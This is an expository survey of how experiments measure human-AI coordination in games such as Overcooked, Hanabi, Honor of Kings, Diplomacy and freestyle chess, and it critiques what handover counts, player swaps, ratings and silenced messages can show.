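An agent may leave an onion on the counter for reasons that have little to do with teamwork. If its training partners rarely used the counters, it has never learned to handle a counter full of onions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in agents published with the original research game. When a human put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, although they had the skills to make more soup.

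Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately for each kitchen, each playing with copies of itself, and then paired the agents with one another. They also trained a second set of agents whose practice games began from unusual positions, which they collected by recording games between different agents and saving every tenth moment. The second set still practised only with their own copies, so no two agents could develop shared habits.

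In Forced Coordination, practice from unusual positions raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 138 to 193, close to the 200 that these agents scored with copies of themselves. In Counter Circuit, it raised the score from 59 to 140, compared with 184 with copies. The low scores with unfamiliar partners therefore came mostly from trouble with unfamiliar positions rather than from a failure to coordinate, though a gap of 44 points remained in Counter Circuit.

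This may explain the zeros with the scripted partner. HSP earned 120 points and FCP earned 60 with copies of themselves in the same kitchen, so an agent that preferred to work alone should still have served some soup. More likely, the onions on the counter confused the agents or the scripted cook blocked the corridor. The inference is indirect, because HSP and FCP had trained with more varied partners than Gessler and colleagues' agents had.

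Gessler and colleagues also designed kitchens where practice from unusual positions is not enough. The cooks see only what is near them, there are several recipes, and in some kitchens only one cook can see which recipe to make. Agents that trained with copies of themselves invented private signals that strangers could not understand, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In the simplest kitchen of this kind, agents with the extra practice averaged 156 points with their copies and −17 with unfamiliar partners, because wrong dishes lose points. A low score there is much better evidence of a failure to coordinate.

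### What a low count leaves open

Dividing the work sensibly can also mean few handovers. Suppose a person and an agent can each serve two soups a minute alone, and together they serve four by using separate pots. They pass nothing to each other, so the count is zero. Synergy is still two soups a minute, because removing either cook would halve the output. This can happen because the game rewards quantity. It could not happen with the hotel reviews, where a second label for the same review adds nothing to the number of reviews done.

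Players can also coordinate without handing anything over. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an agent that predicts its partner's next move. In one example, the agent predicts that the person will deliver a finished soup, so it prepares onions for the next pot instead of going for the same dish. A count of handovers misses this kind of coordination.

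A low count therefore shows that the players seldom relied on each other's actions, but not whether the team failed or which player did the work. It could come from a person carrying an idle agent, an agent carrying an idle person, or two cooks working efficiently side by side. To tell these apart, researchers would need each player's score alone in the same kitchen, which Biswas and colleagues do not report. Some earlier Overcooked studies measured the share of tasks each player completed, which would also help, although it does not show whether one player's work depended on the other's.

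More handovers do not necessarily improve the result either. In preliminary training runs, Biswas and colleagues changed what the agents learned to maximise from points alone to

points + 0.3 × reward for constructive interdependence.

Over 5 million steps of training, constructive interdependencies rose steadily for FCP, MEP and HSP, while points from the task stayed about the same. Biswas and colleagues take this as evidence that agents can learn to cooperate without a loss in performance. But it also means the extra handovers did not raise the team's score. An agent trained this way might learn to pass onions it could just as easily have carried. The looping test would detect an onion passed back and forth, but not one passed needlessly across the counter and then used in a soup. The reported results are training curves, so they do not show whether people would find the retrained agents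 better partners.

### Scores and ratings in Hanabi

Researchers can also ask players to rate their partner. In Counter Circuit, players gave an average of 3.33 out of 5, slightly above the neutral 3, to the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, even though the agents had left most of those attempts unanswered. The p-value of 0.003 overstates the evidence that the average is above neutral, because the test treats the 169 ratings as independent when at most 36 people gave them. Still, the players clearly felt less ignored than one would expect from the handover data.

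In the card game *Hanabi*, the mismatch went the other way, as teams scored well but the partners were unpopular. Two players build five coloured stacks of cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Each sees the other's cards but not their own. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to point out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Without hints a player mostly guesses, so the game comes close to requiring cooperation.

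In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with Other-Play, which learned the game through a method designed for playing with strangers. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), though with so few people a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. But people trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and preferred playing with it.

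Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players rated Other-Play worse than novices did. After the agent failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

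*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 241 people each played with two agents from a pool of eight. The team's score correlated with people's ratings of the teamwork at 0.35, which means score differences account for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Without an agent that moved at random, the correlation was 0.20, or about 4% of the variation. Some learned agents trained to avoid private conventions got among the highest ratings, so people did not dislike learned agents in general. Visible mistakes seem to have mattered to players, who could click a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. Of the clicks made after an agent played a card, 43% concerned a card already known to be unplayable.

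Neither experiment included a human partner for comparison. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems. It used Hanabi games in which 94 people played with another person as well as with a rule-based agent and a learned one. Such ratings can help predict whether people will want to keep working with an AI. They are poor evidence of who produced the score, since how much a player likes a partner may not match how much that partner contributes.

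### Language models in the kitchen

The agents in the study by Biswas and colleagues were neural networks trained on the game, and language models have since done much better with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that plays it. The models tested each program by having it play with copies of itself, and Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test it with. No model had access to the programs from other runs. The finished program ran without further help from the model. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs.

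In all six new OvercookedV2 kitchens, these programs beat the earlier methods that Gessler and colleagues had tested. In one kitchen, where the cooks must work out a shared signal during the game, the best earlier method averaged 23 points with unfamiliar partners, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens when asked, so it probably had not simply memorised published solutions. Because the cooks in these kitchens have different information, the scores are better evidence of coordination than a high score in Counter Circuit.

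The partners were still programs, and models with similar training may share habits that people lack. The test closest to play with people was in Hanabi. When Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written description of human players' conventions, Fable's programs averaged 20.3 points with a bot that follows those conventions, compared with 5.6 for the best earlier method. A combination of such a program and a trained neural network scored up to 21.8 points with bots trained on more than 147,000 human games, compared with 19.7 for the best earlier method. Chirra and colleagues caution against reading these results as evidence of effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

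Two other 2026 studies did use human partners. For *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) designed a kitchen with three possible salads, each of which needs one ingredient from each player's side. To succeed, the players must settle on the same salad without talking. The researchers first trained artificial partners to adapt to fixed strategies, then trained the agent with those partners. In games with 25 people, the agent succeeded more often than agents from earlier methods, and people found it more responsive. Success is more informative here than in Counter Circuit, because an agent that ignores its partner can succeed only if the partner goes along with its choice.

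The researchers built the agent that predicts its partner's next move by converting a language model's reasoning into readable decision rules. They compared the full agent with two reduced versions in games with people. The full agent earned the highest average score in all five kitchens, and the version without predictions earned the lowest. This comparison is more informative about teamwork than the score alone, because it suggests that part of the score came from anticipating what the person would do.

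Partners that use language can also coordinate by talking, but a count of handovers misses this. If one cook writes "I'll get the dishes" and the other goes for onions, they have coordinated without passing an object. *CollabBench* (2026) provides instructions for rating language-model partners in Overcooked on the quality of the interaction rather than on whether they complete the task. The evaluator reads the dialogue and the list of actions, and judges whether a move that looks helpful was a response to the person or a coincidence. This covers more kinds of coordination than the interdependence count, but the result depends on the evaluator's judgement, whereas the count is the same for anyone who applies the same definitions to the same game log.

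## Team-game experiments that swap players or remove communication

Counting handovers misses coordination between players who don't pass anything to each other, so researchers can instead change the team and see how its results change. They can replace one member, for example an AI with a person, while keeping the teammates and opponents the same. They can also keep every member and cut the messages between them.

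A swap measures the effect of removing a team member and putting someone else in their place. The change in score depends on both the newcomer's skill and how well they fit in with the others, so a strong newcomer who keeps getting in the way can look weak.

Removing messages leaves each player's skill unchanged, so a lower score should come from losing what the messages contributed. But a team that does equally well without messages may still be coordinating, because players can watch each other. *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (2025) analyses 34 four-person teams in an online search-and-rescue task that restricted communication, so members had to infer each other's intentions from their movements.

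Most of the AI players in these experiments are old. DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents date from 2018, OpenAI's *Dota 2* system from 2019, the basic *Honor of Kings* agent from 2020 and Meta's *Diplomacy* player, Cicero, from 2022. The programs that Chirra and colleagues tested in 2026 were far better with unfamiliar partners than earlier methods, so the older win rates are a poor guide to how well current AI plays with people. The experimental designs can still separate an AI's strength from its coordination with teammates, however good the AI is.

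### Putting people into a team of agents

*Honor of Kings* is a five-a-side battle arena game like *Dota 2*. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 30 experienced human players join teams of AI agents. Half the humans ranked in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%. The opponents were always five copies of an agent as strong as the best one then available for the game.

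Five of these agents should win half their matches against five copies, because the two sides are identical. When one top player replaced an agent, the team won 42% of its matches. It won 26% with two top players and 8% with three. When one ordinary player replaced an agent, the win rate fell to 23%. In all these matches, the agents followed their own plans and exchanged no messages with people.

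The opponents and the remaining teammates did not change, so the drops in win rate mainly measure how much weaker each person was than the agent they replaced. The agents carried the single-human teams in the strict sense, because replacing the person with another agent would have raised the win rate by 8 percentage points on teams with a top player and by 27 on teams with an ordinary one.

Some of the fall may come from poor fit, because the agents learned by playing with copies of themselves and people play differently. The 19-point gap between the top players (42%) and the ordinary players (23%) is the experiment's clearest measure of individual strength. It avoids most of the problem of fit, since both groups were people playing with the same unfamiliar agents.

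The win rate also falls faster than individual weakness easily explains. In rating systems such as chess's Elo, a fixed loss of strength multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. Here the first top player cut the odds by 28%, the second by about half and the third by three-quarters. Each added person may have disrupted some of the coordination the agents had learned with each other. But teams with more people played fewer matches, so the pattern could be partly chance.

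The 50% starting point is an assumption. Gao and colleagues slowed the agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring them closer to top players, but do not say whether they also slowed the opponents. If they slowed only the teammates, an all-agent team would have won less than half its matches, and adding the first top player lowered the team's win rate by less than 8 points.

### Adding commands between people and agents

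Gao and colleagues then let people and agents exchange commands. Each command lasts 20 seconds and specifies one of 144 squares on the map and something to do there, such as killing a dragon. People send commands by dragging a signal onto the map. Each agent estimates how much every command it has received would help the team, compares the commands with its own plan, and carries out the best option. Every 20 seconds, the system picks the most valuable of the agents' own plans and sends it to the people as a signal.

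As a control, some teams had agents that chose among commands at random. The win rates were as follows.

| Team | No messages | Commands chosen at random | Commands chosen by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary player, 4 agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| 1 top player, 4 agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| 2 top players, 3 agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| 3 top players, 2 agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

Choosing commands by value raised the win rate by 10 to 14 points in every kind of team. The people and opponents were the same, and the agents fought about as well as before, so most of the gain should come from coordination. Teams that chose commands at random did worse than teams that sent none, which shows that messages help only if the agents respond to the right ones.

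The response rates support this reading. Agents carried out 73% of the top players' commands. Top players carried out 79% of the agents' commands, about the same as the 75% they carried out for each other, but only 36% when the agents sent random commands.

However, part of the gain may come from the agents making decisions for people. An ordinary player who follows a stronger agent's commands will play better even if the agents ignore what the player wants. That is closer to substitution than to mutual adjustment, although following a command is still coordination in the broad sense. Gao and colleagues could have separated substitution from mutual adjustment with one condition in which only people sent commands and another in which only agents did, but in every condition with messages, both people and agents sent them.

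The agents that chose commands by value also had an extra trained network, which can help a team even without people in it. Teams of five such agents that could message each other won 57.8% of matches against the original agent, compared with 49.2% for silent agents. Gao and colleagues barred the agents from messaging each other in matches with people, so this gain could not inflate the human results.

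Motivation is harder to rule out, because top players may have tried harder with teammates they liked. They gave the agents that responded well an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the silent ones. The win rates are also uncertain. If players divided their 20 single-human matches evenly among the three kinds of agent, each win rate comes from about 100 matches, and a 12-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points. A single gain of that size could be luck, but four similar gains are more convincing.

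One top player and four agents won 54% of games, more than the 50% that five silent agents would win but less than the 57.8% won by five agents that message each other. The experiment shows that communication recovers much of what a team loses when a person joins, but not that a top player adds anything to the best team of agents.

### Agents that help players reach their own goals

People also play for reasons other than winning. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 players to choose their main goals in *Honor of Kings*. The most popular was a high "most valuable player" (MVP) score, ahead of winning the match. The researchers then trained agents to help players reach the four most popular goals besides winning.

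An agent that earns a reward whenever its human partner does well may learn the wrong lesson, because the person would often have done well anyway. Gao and colleagues therefore first estimated how well a person would do from each situation with the original agents as teammates. They subtracted this baseline from how well the person was expected to do after a particular action by the new agent. The difference is the **human gain**:

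Δ(s, a) = E[Gᴴ | s, a] − V₀(s)

Here, s is the situation, a is the agent's action, Gᴴ is the person's total future reward and V₀(s) is the baseline. The person's reward counts things like kills, assists and resources collected. The agent learned to help only from actions with a positive gain, and it kept its original reward for winning.

Gao and colleagues also trained an agent without the baseline, on the person's whole reward, and tested it with a program that imitates human players. This agent followed its partner around for the entire match, and its team won far less often.

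In matches with people, the original agent and the agent trained on human gain had these results:

| | Top players, original agent | Top players, helping agent | Ordinary players, original agent | Ordinary players, helping agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Multiple kills ("highlights") | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
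| Overall rating out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Both groups preferred the helping agent, though they won less often with it. Each group had 15 people, who played 20 matches each. If those matches were split evenly between the two agents, each group played 150 with each agent, and the top players won 78 (52%) with the other agent and 70 (46.7%) with the helping agent. A difference of eight wins could easily be chance. But the helping agent also won slightly less often in simulated tests of 10,000 games per agent, so it probably does lower the win rate slightly.

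These win rates cannot be compared with those from 2023 because the opponents were different. The new opposing team had four original agents and one program imitating a human player, so it was weaker than a team of five original agents if the imitator was weaker than the agent it replaced.

The MVP scores show that individual statistics can mislead when used to judge people. Ordinary players with the helping agent scored higher than top players with the original agent (9.10 against 8.86) but won fewer of their matches (30% against 52%). In one match, the helping agent could have killed a monster but left it to its partner, who got the credit. The original agent had competed for it.

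Human gain is similar to augmentation, T − H, but it compares a person playing with a helpful agent to the same person playing with an ordinary one. A positive gain therefore shows that the helpful agent helps more than the ordinary one. It does not measure how well the person would do without AI, which would be hard to test in a game that needs five players on each side.

### Replacing a teammate whose solo skill is known

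The *Honor of Kings* experiments had no solo scores from which to predict the effect of a swap. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) collected solo scores in *Super Mario Meets AI*, using a minigame from *Super Mario Party* in which players have one minute to grab ingredients for a recipe. Each person played four rounds alone, then joined a two-person team. Two teams shared a screen and had to keep their characters from crashing into each other.

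In a 2024 interview with Harvard Business Review, Kogut said that the game's built-in AI, playing alone, collected 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for people, and that only 3% of the people beat it. After six rounds of team play, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the AI. In the next round, the teams with the AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both people. The gap halved over the following four rounds and disappeared in the last round.

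The AI reduced these teams' performance by more than 8% when their members' solo scores are taken into account. If those scores simply added up, two people would collect 12.8 ingredients per round, and a person with the AI would collect 13.9, or 9% more. A team 8% below the human pairs would collect about 11.8, which is 15% less than its members' solo scores predict. Even in the last round, when the two kinds of team were level, the mixed teams gained nothing from having a stronger member.

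Adding solo scores is a rough method because teammates reach for the same ingredients, but it fits the team results quite well. Over the last six rounds, the mixed teams collected three fewer ingredients in total than unchanged teams, a loss Kogut puts at 4%. That implies the human pairs collected about 12.5 ingredients per round, close to the predicted 12.8.

The shortfall comes partly from poor coordination and partly from people putting in less effort, which lowers the team's score even when players coordinate well. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* describes players bumping into each other more often after the AI arrived. People also became less productive individually. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that they trusted the team less and put in less effort, and that 84% preferred their human teammates.

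Any new teammate might also disrupt a pair that has practised together for six rounds. *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"* (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019) proposed to test this by giving some teams a new human instead of the AI. A later version of the design in the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record trials in economics, has three equal groups: teams that receive an AI, teams that receive a new person, and teams that stay the same. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of the AI from the effect of having any new teammate, which comparing AI teams with unchanged teams cannot do.

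When *Harvard Business Review* asked whether disruption alone could explain the drop, Kogut pointed to the all-human teams that played next to a mixed team on the screen. They also did worse in the first round after the swap, and he said that only the arrival of an AI had this effect. An AI can therefore lower the performance of people who are not on its team, and an experiment that scored only the mixed teams would miss that drop.

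Performance fell most in teams of weaker players, while teams of the best players collected slightly more ingredients with the AI than before, so the average loss is a poor prediction for any particular team. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that, when an AI gives advice, people who are good at a task also make better use of the AI. The same pattern may apply here, though skill in the minigame may simply mean being better at avoiding collisions.

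Another approach is to match the AI's skill to that of the people. Medical Xpress' *Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (2023) describes an experiment at the University of Newcastle that did this with a game like *Pong*. Pairs of people still beat human-AI pairs. Swapping equally skilled players should not change the score, so the difference is good evidence of a coordination problem, or of people trying less hard with a machine.

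The *Super Mario Party* result also counts against a long-standing hypothesis, described by Qin (2025), that a good AI teammate should combine human-like behaviour with superhuman intelligence. The Mario AI was better at the task than almost everyone, but that did not make it a good teammate for most teams.

### Mixed teams in capture the flag and *Dota 2*

In capture the flag, a team scores by taking the other side's flag back to its own base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 DeepMind agents together to play it in a version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. The agents saw only the screen and the game points, and could not send messages. The researchers then ran a tournament that mixed agents and experienced human players as teammates and opponents, in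 teams of two, on maps that none of them had seen.

Two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than two people. A person beat two agents only when paired with another agent, and even then the chance of winning was 5%. Jaderberg and colleagues think this suggests that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never met.

The 5% is weak evidence of cooperation, because the agent could have won those games almost alone. Replacing one of two people with a much stronger player should raise the team's chances even if the teammates ignore each other. To show cooperation, the researchers would have to compare the mixed team with one in which the agent's partner stands still. If the mixed team does no better, the agent is carrying the team.

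Jaderberg and colleagues tested one source of the agents' strength. The agents hit 80% of the opponents they aimed at and people hit 48%, so the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level. The agents won less often but still beat people. Weakening one ability and leaving the others intact shows how much that ability contributes, which swapping the whole player cannot do. The agents' remaining advantage could come from better navigation, faster reactions or better teamwork.

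In a separate test, two professional game testers who could talk freely played against the same two agents for twelve hours and ended up winning 25% of games. Communication may have helped, but so may their professional experience and long practice against agents that never changed. The test had no silent version of the same match for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the talking contributed.

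OpenAI Five played *Dota 2* with five copies of the same software. Project members tested it against people, including in a match against the professional team OG and a public event called the Arena, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Farhi and colleagues, 2019). Only 42 human teams beat the bots in three days, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. This is strong evidence that the bots were good opponents under the event's restricted rules and character pool.

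The cooperative matches measured much less. In the one OpenAI describes, the *Dota 2* personalities Sheever and Blitz played against Capitalist and ODPixel, with three bots on each side. Both teams had the same bots, and one team had to win whether or not the bots cooperated with the people, so the result doesn't show what the bots contributed. Sheever enjoyed the match and said of one bot, "my Viper gave his life for me at some point". The sacrifice may have been help or just the bot's usual way of playing.

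Another 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode in the Arena, but those matches also lacked a comparison. OpenAI could have learned more by having the same people play some matches with bots and others with human strangers, against opponents of fixed strength. The matches show only that people and bots could play on the same team and that at least one player enjoyed it.

### Removing messages in *Diplomacy*

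*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territories called supply centres. Players negotiate in private and then submit their moves. They need allies to make progress, but only one can win outright, so most alliances end in betrayal. The AI Cicero combines a system for planning moves with a language model that negotiates in ordinary English. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average, so some people credited it with mastering negotiation.

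Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero's success depended on its messages. They ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages while the other four played in silence. Those three sent ordinary messages in 60 games, only messages about moves in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the rest.

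The starting country mattered much more than the messages. Copies that played as France ended with 2.8 more supply centres than those that played as Russia, the median country (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). In the best messaging condition, copies discussed only moves and ended with 0.2 more centres than with random messages (−0.5 to 0.9). The messages may have made no difference, but they may also have added nearly one centre.

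Cicero therefore seems to win mostly through planning, at least against copies of itself. The result may not carry over to other partners, because copies of the same program choose moves in the same way and may be able to predict each other without talking. People and Cicero have less in common, so they might need messages more.

The rivalry in *Diplomacy* also makes the score a poor measure of cooperation. Supply centres are limited, so once players have claimed them all, one player can gain a centre only if another loses it. If every alliance became more effective, the average score would stay the same. A useful message in *Diplomacy* may also be a lie that helps the sender at the partner's expense, whereas better coordination in *Honor of Kings* helps all five members of a team.

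Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which people took two to four of the seven seats and copies of Cicero took the rest. Cicero won 20, but its copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. The supply centres are clearer evidence of its strength, because Cicero averaged more than people did with every country, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

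The researchers also measured coordination more directly in these games. Before each round of negotiation, people entered their planned moves, and the researchers recorded Cicero's plans from inside the program. A suggestion counted as successful persuasion if the other player had not planned the suggested move but then made it. This measures whether messages change behaviour, which neither the final score nor a count of handovers can show.

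| Sender | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as likely to adopt a suggestion from another person as one from Cicero. Cicero changed its plans even less often, whoever made the suggestion. It thus coordinated relatively little through messages but still outplayed most people, so a high score would have been a misleading sign of negotiating skill.

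The persuasion rates are approximate. A program extracted suggested moves from free conversation, and about one in five of the cases it identified as persuasion were wrong. A player may also change plans for unrelated reasons and happen to make the suggested move. People also knew that an AI was playing and became good at recognising it. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people, although Cicero broke its commitments less often than they did. Some may have ignored even good advice from Cicero because they distrusted it.

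Wongkamjan and colleagues silenced Cicero only in games against itself. Cicero could talk in every game with people, so we can't tell from its wins in those games how often it would have won without talking.

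## The tournament record of chess players using engines

Unlike *Diplomacy* and *Honor of Kings*, chess has a long record of people and programs each playing alone. A chess **engine** is a program that searches possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to. By about 2005 the best engines were stronger than any person. A **centaur** is a human player who chooses moves with the help of engines, and people who argue that AI will augment workers often cite centaurs. The important comparison for that argument is between a centaur and an engine playing alone.

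Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%, where a draw counts as half a win.

### From advanced chess to freestyle

Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 and then proposed that people and computers play as partners. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, he describes the first such match, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. Each player had a PC running a chess program, in a format he called advanced chess. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but they drew the match with computers 3–3.

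Kasparov's explanation is that the engines removed his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that giving two people the same engine narrows the gap between them. The match can't show synergy, because no engine played alone under the same conditions.

In freestyle chess, entrants could use any number of engines, databases and human advisers, or leave an engine to play by itself. The main series was the PAL/CSS Freestyle tournaments, eight online events held from 2005 to 2008. Their sponsor, the PAL Group in Abu Dhabi, also developed Hydra, a chess supercomputer.

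A team called ZackS won the first event. Its members were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Those ratings are ordinary for club players. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had engines and a strong human partner.

Kasparov concluded from this that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

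### What the 2005 result can support

The part of the claim about computers rests largely on Hydra's poor showing. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) lists the scores from the eight-round main event. ZackS led with 6.5 points. A 16-processor Hydra playing without human help scored 3.5, and a 32-processor Hydra with human intervention scored 4. Hydra's team had installed the 32-processor version two days earlier and had not fully tested it. The version with human intervention and twice the processors therefore scored only half a point more, and the software problems make even that difference hard to interpret.

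The winners explained their process in Stephen and Cramton's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually chose up to three candidate moves, either from their own experience or because their engines agreed on them. They then analysed different lines on separate computers. When one of them found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the scores from two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

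They also prepared openings thoroughly. In the game that decided the final, they used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. It included a pawn advance on move 16 that he had found in a recent correspondence game. By that move they had more time on their clock than at the start, because each move added a few seconds, while Dobrov was down to about 54 of his 60 minutes. On move 23, almost every engine ranked the same move first, but they attacked the position of Dobrov's queen instead and played the engines' move a turn later.

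This is fairly full coordination, since the players adjusted to what the engines found and directed what the engines examined next. But it also makes "weak human" a misleading label. Stephen was weak at ordinary chess but very experienced at the kind of play the tournament involved. During the event, he told ChessBase that his main qualification was having played over 10,000 engine games on the server.

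Kasparov inferred the "better process" from the result, and nobody had scored the teams' methods before the games. To test the claim, organisers could have given Dobrov the amateurs' method and computers, or had the three computers choose moves by a fixed rule without either amateur. Without the second test, we don't know how much of the score Cramton and Stephen added.

Luck is a smaller worry, though the final alone is weak evidence against it. ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws. If two equal teams drew 62% of their games, as the finalists did in the sixth event, one or the other would still win a four-game match about two times in three. The earlier rounds are better evidence, because ZackS finished a full point ahead of everyone else in both the qualifier (6 out of 7) and the main event (6.5 out of 8).

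The team did not stay on top, ranking 33rd of 118 entries after 65 games in the July 2007 rating list in Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Vasik Rajlich, an international master who wrote the engine Rybka, had won two of the first six events. Four days before the 2005 final, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had tentatively concluded that the strongest player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. The amateurs' win showed that a centaur could win without a grandmaster, but it did not establish that process generally matters more than chess skill.

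### Engines and centaurs in the same event

The sixth tournament, in 2007, is more useful for comparing centaurs with engines, because both entered in large numbers. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that about half of the 112 participants let an engine play automatically. An engine-only entry called Mission Control, which ran Rybka on 32 processors, came first in the main event with 6.5 out of 8. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engine-only.

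In the final, by contrast, Nickel describes all of the top four as centaurs, and Mission Control came sixth with 4 points out of 9, two behind Rajlich's team. In the first round, a centaur called Flyingfatman steered Mission Control into a sharp opening and then played an unusual move outside its stored openings. The engine kept playing quickly and found the losing line, which depended on a sacrifice several moves ahead, two or three moves too late. Players call this limit on how far an engine looks ahead its *horizon*.

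Here a person apparently knew of a flaw in the engine that its own search could not correct in time. Still, the entries don't divide cleanly into centaurs and engines. Flyingfatman had qualified mostly by letting an engine play alone. Another of the top four, Klosterfrau, played only two of its nine games in the final as a centaur and left the rest to an engine. Mission Control's operator partly attributed its improvement since the previous event to a better opening book, so a person had contributed to the "engine-only" entry before the games began.

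### Regan's comparison of 850 performances

Researchers can judge the moves instead of counting wins. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, did this in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments, each with at least 100 moves, to 849 performances by engines alone from the same years. About half of the engine performances came from international computer tournaments, and the others were ten-game segments of matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines.

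Regan evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013. For each performance, he measured how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice and how much worse they scored than that choice on average. If freestyle and engine-only play were equally good, each should take about half of the top places.

Freestyle entries took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by agreement. They took slightly less than half when ranked by average error, because the CEGT engines had much lower error than the engines in other computer tournaments.

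The two measures can disagree because a move that is not Stockfish's first choice may be almost as good. The kind of position also affects them differently. When only one move avoids disaster, nearly every strong player finds it, which raises agreement with Stockfish without reflecting extra skill.

Centaurs produced more positions in which a strong player would be expected to choose an engine's top move. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, used a statistical model to predict how often a player of a given strength would match the first choice of another engine, Rybka 3. For a player rated 3050, the model predicted 65.0% agreement in the positions from three freestyle finals and 59.5% in those from engine-only games of the period. The positions therefore probably explain part of why freestyle players agreed with Rybka more often than engines playing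 alone did. People helped create those positions, which shows that they influenced the style of play but not necessarily that they improved it.

Using several engines could also raise agreement with Stockfish, because a move that two or three engines all recommend is more likely to be Stockfish's choice. A team that just played the consensus of its engines would score highly on this measure without any human judgement about chess, much as a vote over several attempts strengthens an AI-alone baseline.

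Other differences between the two groups affect both measures:

- **Time.** Freestyle players had between 60 and 90 minutes per game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. The CEGT engines had two hours for the first 40 moves alone, which favours the engines.
- **Hardware.** CEGT ran each engine on one processor core. Some freestyle entries used four or more processors, and one finalist in ChessBase's *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (2006) describes borrowing a faster machine from Rajlich and running two copies of Rybka. This favours freestyle.
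- **Who was playing.** The 850 performances include engine-only entries, so they are not all by centaurs.
- **The judge.** Regan's earlier study used Rybka 3, which could favour the many teams that had used earlier versions of Rybka. Stockfish 4 reduces that bias. But it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, less time than the players had, so it may have counted some deep moves as errors.

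Regan and colleagues also estimated Elo ratings from the quality of the moves, as measured with Rybka 3. The second column leaves out all moves after the 60th, because engine-only games tended to last much longer.

| Games | All moves | To move 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–2008 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–2008 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

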